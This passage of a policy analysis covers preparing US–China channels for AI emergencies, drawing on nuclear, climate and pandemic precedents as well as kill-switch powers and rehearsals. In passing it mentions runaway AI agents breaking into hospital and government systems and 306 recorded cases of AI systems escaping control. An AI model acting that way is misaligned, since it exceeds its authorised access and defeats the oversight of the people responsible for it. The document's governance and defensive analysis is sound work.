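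The agreement would have its own problems. Armed forces don't want a spy craft to reveal its presence, and underwater craft can't easily broadcast. Distances designed for ships don't suit a swarm of several hundred small drones. A government could fake a loss of contact to excuse a deliberate probe, though the excuse would be less convincing each time. Beijing might also object, as it does to hotlines, that safer encounters would encourage more American patrols near its coast. Limiting the agreement to craft that have already lost contact would partly meet that objection, because it would not settle whether the patrol should have been there.

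Brookings separates measures that prevent a military AI crisis from those that limit its effects. Declarations are almost entirely preventive, and they prevent a crisis only if they lead someone to change a system or a procedure. An incidents agreement both prevents and limits, because keeping a distance makes a collision less likely and the lost-contact signal helps stop a collision from escalating into a fight.

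Warning systems could have operational rules too. The United States already tries to confirm a missile warning with two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar. A government could also require that the two checks not depend on the same AI model, so that one fault can't produce two matching alarms. A rival couldn't verify compliance, but the rule would change what officers on duty do, which a promise of "human control" alone doesn't.

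### Declarations and rules in an emergency

The table applies the five questions to the Shenzhen understanding and to the agreement outlined above.

| | Declaration on human control | Autonomous incidents agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New information? | Hardly any, since an insincere government would say the same | Yes, that the craft has lost contact |
| In time? | It predates the crisis but says nothing about this one | Within seconds, if the signal works |
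| Something to act on? | No | Yes, with distances and a way to return the craft |
| When relations are bad? | The words survive, but neither side may believe them | Crews can follow it without calling their leaders |
| Cost of ignoring it? | Almost none, because nobody can see a breach | A collision, or evidence against the offender at the next review |

Neither would help much if an AI agent broke into a system or someone stole a model, which are problems for the incident channel. A declaration might make Beijing slightly more willing to believe that nobody ordered a stray craft to approach.

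Incidents agreements also take longer to negotiate than one-sentence declarations. Washington and Moscow signed theirs only after several years of naval harassment. The quickest start would be a short annex on how uncrewed surface vessels behave when they lose contact with their operators. These vessels can easily broadcast a signal and usually move slowly enough for a crew to react. The American and Chinese officers who already meet each year to discuss encounters at sea could draft the annex and test the signal with two small boats before anyone relies on it near a warship.

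## What has to be ready before the crisis

Two governments can promise in one sentence to warn each other about AI accidents, but each needs the seven things in this table before it can send a useful warning.

| Part | What it settles | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | What each side has promised to do | Officials negotiate while the agent is still running |
| Threshold | Which events call for a warning | The officer on duty has to guess, and will probably wait |
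| Named host with staff on call | Who answers at night and at weekends | The warning sits in an inbox, as OpenAI's did at Services Australia |
| Legal authority to share company information | What a government may pass on, and to whom | Lawyers hold up the message |
| Message format | What the first notice contains | The first reply is a list of questions |
| Power to act on the notice | Who can disconnect a machine or stop a model | Officials know about the danger but can't end it |
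| Rehearsal | Whether the rest works | People find the gaps during the emergency |

An official could draft a message format in an afternoon, while a law granting the power to stop a model may take years to pass. Two environmental and nuclear treaties show how much time an earlier draft can save.

### Chernobyl and Kigali

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later because only three states had to commit to it first.

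Government experts wrote the draft in less than four weeks that summer. They could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in January 1985, covering which releases of radioactivity a country should report to its neighbours and what it should tell them. The Soviet Union didn't follow the guidelines in April 1986, so they did nothing for people downwind of the reactor, but they made the treaty quicker to write.

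The convention settles most of the seven parts in a few pages. A state must give notice "forthwith" if an accident causes, or may cause, a release across a border that could affect another state's radiological safety. The notice covers the time, place and likely cause of the accident, the release and the weather. Each state names a contact point that must be available at all times.

Governments have rarely needed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, since few accidents send dangerous amounts of radioactivity abroad. The clearest major case is Fukushima, where Japan began reporting to the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day of the tsunami, 11 March 2011. It is difficult to count exactly how often the convention has been used because governments also report smaller events to the agency without invoking it.

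The convention's weak point is that the country responsible for sending the notice judges whether an accident is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that an accident there was the source. The levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

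Neighbours at least detected the ruthenium, whereas nobody outside OpenAI detected the Medicare break-in. An AI version of the convention would therefore depend much more on companies reporting to their own governments, and copying its text wouldn't ensure that they report.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 had a much longer wait. Chatham House presents it as a US-led draft that was ready years before governments agreed to it. The amendment commits countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases found mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Its main purpose is to slow global warming. Chatham House also credits it with speeding up protection of the ozone layer, but HFCs do very little harm to ozone.

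Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own proposal. India and several Gulf states resisted for years, partly because of the cost of substitutes. The final text set different timetables for different groups of countries, with developed countries starting cuts in 2019 and India freezing its use only in 2028.

Governments took seven years to adopt the Kigali Amendment after the first draft, with no emergency pushing them to act. After the Chernobyl explosion, they adopted the nuclear accident conventions within five months. A draft is useful once governments want an agreement, but it does little to persuade them to seek one.

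### Ready-made drafts and automatic triggers

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for an AI crisis. States would first agree on the core of a draft, including its scope, main duties and the terms it uses. They could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they decide to bring it into force. The rest would be written as modules, so governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would monitor compliance.

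The core text of an agreement might require a prompt warning and a named contact, with separate annexes for break-ins, stolen models and stray military drones. After a model was stolen, governments could adopt the annex on theft without having to settle the rules for drones.

The researchers also want governments to agree in advance on "red lines", the kinds of AI risk they will not accept. Crossing one would start a set procedure. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for instance, governments would begin reporting threats to each other. At home, emergency powers would take effect automatically under conditions defined beforehand. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and contact other governments, subject to court oversight and public scrutiny.

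Chatham House's three case studies support some of this advice better than the rest, and the financial crisis is the best case for modular drafts. In April 2008 two US Treasury officials wrote a ten-page plan called "Break the Glass", which proposed buying troubled mortgage assets and listed alternatives, including putting money directly into banks. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue that October, after the House first voted it down. The law was broad enough for the Treasury to switch within two weeks from buying assets to buying bank shares, and the plan helped because it covered both options.

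Bank regulation also has a working automatic trigger. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have scored the largest banks, and those that score above a set level face closer supervision and must hold more capital. This works because regulators already have the banks' figures and can spend months reviewing them. An AI trigger would have to work within hours, using evidence that a company holds.

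COVID-19 is the hardest case for the proposal, because governments had already agreed on rules. The International Health Regulations of 2005 required them to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and to keep a contact point that was always reachable. Yet WHO staff first learned of the outbreak from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. On 23 January 2020, WHO's emergency committee was divided over whether to advise declaring an emergency, and WHO declared one a week later. An automatic trigger might have saved that week, but not the time lost before China shared what it knew.

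Chatham House concludes that governance after a crisis works best when harm falls evenly on the major powers, institutions already exist, people agree on the cause, and someone has the authority to act. Preparation can put the institutions and the authority in place, but it has little influence over who is harmed.

By that test, model theft is the emergency where US–China cooperation is most promising. An American AI agent breaking into a Chinese hospital's systems looks more like COVID-19, with one country harmed and another both under suspicion and holding the evidence. Officials should probably write the annex on theft first and put more effort into the one on break-ins.

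### Permission to share a company's information

Even with a ready-made text, an official can't forward everything a company says. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. An address used by a runaway agent probably isn't a trade secret, but a description of the company's test system might be. A careful duty officer would ask a lawyer, and getting an answer on a Saturday night could take longer than the rest of the process.

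Companies could give the government permission beforehand to forward certain facts to any foreign government whose people or systems are in danger. These might be the affected machines, the times, the addresses the agent used and a technical contact. Sharing anything else would still need the company's consent. The permission could be a short addition to the agreements that CAISI already has with major American developers to evaluate their models before release, according to Elmgren and Koh.

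This adds little burden for developers, since the victim would need those facts anyway. It would not determine what intelligence agencies will release, or help with a developer that has not signed any agreement.

A Chinese company may have to report an incident to its own regulator, but that doesn't mean the regulator is allowed to tell Washington. China's secrecy rules are broad and a mistake could end an official's career, so Beijing would also need to approve the list of facts in advance.

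### Rehearsals

Britain had a plan for a cyberattack on its health service before the WannaCry ransomware struck in May 2017. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, later found that the health department had not tested the plan locally. It wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response. Hospitals reported the attack to several different bodies, including the police, and some staff switched to WhatsApp because they could no longer use email.

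Chatham House adds that some hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them in time. An afternoon's rehearsal using only telephones could have exposed these problems.

CISA, the US cyber security agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving an AI system. Scale AI hosted a second exercise in San Francisco that September, based on an incident in the financial sector.

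The main public result was a playbook, published in January 2025, about seven months after the first exercise. It includes a checklist of what companies should tell CISA about an AI incident, which is close to a finished message format. But the playbook relies on companies sharing voluntarily, and the 2015 information-sharing law that gives them legal protection for doing so expires this month.

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants play senior US officials at an emergency meeting. One scenario begins with deadly cyberattacks from an unclear source, and players must consider whether a foreign state or an AI system acting alone is responsible. Their choices depended heavily on which they thought it was. RAND's account of the exercises recommends preparing ways to analyse such an attack quickly and to communicate with other governments.

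These exercises help show what officials would want to know. They are weaker evidence about who could reach whom, because the people who needed to talk were already in the same room. The public accounts don't include how long a company's message took to reach an official who could act on it.

A better test would start with a message sent to the real duty number at an hour staff don't expect. Someone would record when the recipient acknowledged it, when it reached a person with authority and when a hospital engineer had the list of machines. The organisers could send a second message with a false signature to see whether anyone checked. Officials would have to warn senior staff in both capitals that a test was coming that month, so that nobody mistook it for an emergency.

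The value of a rehearsal also depends on fixing the problems it reveals. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise on an influenza pandemic, and found that federal agencies were confused about who was in charge. Some of the same confusion recurred when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

### Emergency plans that name AI

China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents, as Elmgren and Koh note. The plan sets the general framework, including severity grades and reporting rules, and leaves the handling of particular emergencies to more detailed plans. The listing gives ministries a reason to hold drills and assign staff, but the plan doesn't cover how a duty officer should respond to an AI agent in a hospital network or whom a foreign government should call.

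Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for pressures that build up over time, and put sudden events such as cyberattacks and pandemics in its main list. The chronic category suits AI's effect on jobs or public trust, but not a break-in that is over in three days. Chatham House suggests using such registers to help define when emergency powers begin, which would require an entry for a sudden AI incident.

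In the United States, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to develop standards for responding to AI incidents. The federal practices of October 2026 partly meet that goal. They cover what companies should do, but not which official takes charge when several agencies receive the same report.

### Powers to halt a model

Chatham House distinguishes between two technical controls. A circuit breaker trips when a model produces a particular kind of output, such as help overcoming the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the system. Engineers need to build both before the emergency, and a government that wants to order their use also needs the legal power to do so.

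The European Commission has a version of that power. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. But the provision concerns models on the market, so it may not cover a model still in testing. The process was also designed for regulators who have time to ask for documents and evaluate the model.

American proposals go further. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. The AI Kill Switch Act would put a similar duty on companies whose systems cost more than $100 million in computing to train, alongside its revenue test. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

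Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. He has been elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, which gives him more influence from January. If the bill became law on 3 January, the department would have 90 days to write its rules, so they might not exist until early April.

Consulting several agencies is reasonable before closing down a product that millions of people use, but it is too slow when an AI agent is inside someone's network. Congress could let one official halt a single test or training run for up to 72 hours, and require consultation to extend the halt. The order wouldn't affect the company's services to the public, and the company could ask a court to lift it.

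The order could also specify what has to happen before work restarts. In July OpenAI shut down a compromised server on its own initiative but resumed testing before the attack on Hugging Face. An official with the power to delay that restart would have been more useful than one who could only order the shutdown.

A government might use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes, which is why Chatham House asks for judicial limits and transparency. Shutting down a popular model could also disable hospitals or cut off security teams using it to fight the attack. An order to the developer would not stop a stolen copy. To stop that, officials would need power over the companies renting computers to the thieves, and those companies may be abroad.

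Companies are still planning some of the technical controls. Six told the White House on 3 December that they would have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By the end of December they are to announce a roadmap for tools that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Working tools may follow some time in 2027.

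### How ready is the US–China channel?

In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The table compares the promise with what was public in early December. Secret preparations may be further along.

| Part | Status | What exists | Quickest next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Promised | One sentence from each government, with no procedure | Sign a few pages of working rules |
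| Threshold | Absent | Bessent's word "serious" | Agree on five examples that always call for notice |
| Named host with staff on call | Absent | Trade officials who lead the talks | Exchange two names and two numbers that someone always answers |
| Legal authority to share company information | Absent | No published arrangement | Get developers' consent to forward a fixed list of facts |
| Message format | Absent | Drafts by others | Adopt a one-page form in both languages |
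| Power to act on the notice | China: done, on paper. US: absent | Chinese cybersecurity law lets officials order network operators to act; CISA can only warn private companies | List who can reach hospitals, banks and power companies at night |
| Rehearsal | Absent | No announced test | Send one test message a month |

The agreed text is the furthest along of these preparations. The US wording appears in a White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). NPR reported that Trump's "joint guardrails" came without details or a timetable. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular talks would help, but duty officers also need instructions.

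United Daily News describes the channel as being for "major" AI emergencies, but neither government used that word in its September sentence. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) says the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side could define that threshold alone. It also reports that Beijing insists on reciprocity.

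Some limit is necessary. According to the same commentary, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. Most were presumably minor, and few would involve both countries, but staff at a desk that received even a tenth of them would soon start treating warnings as routine.

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked "who sits at each end" of the line. Huxiu could not identify a Chinese office that had taken it on. One candidate is the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain, according to Elmgren and Koh. On the American side, they point to the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats. Each government should list an office as well as a person, because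 a list of personal contacts would soon be out of date. Trump replaced the White House cyber director this autumn, and CAISI has lost two directors since April.

Elmgren and Koh's sources for a message format include the OECD form and the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both were designed to describe harm after it has happened. The list in the 1986 nuclear convention is a better model for the first notice because it focuses on the information the other country needs to protect people.

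A Chinese official who receives an American warning can order a hospital to disconnect its machines, but American officials have less power to act on a Chinese warning. CISA can issue emergency orders to federal civilian agencies but can only advise a private hospital. Advice may be enough, since a hospital that believes the warning has good reason to act. An up-to-date list of people to call matters more than the power to give orders.

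Most of these gaps can be closed without legislation. If the two governments exchanged contacts in the first week, they could send a test message in the second and adopt a one-page form in the third, while lawyers worked on company consent. They could add a longer list of examples after a few months of use. The new American restrictions on chips, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, are a reason to do this soon, because a dispute could interrupt the talks before the governments have exchanged contacts.
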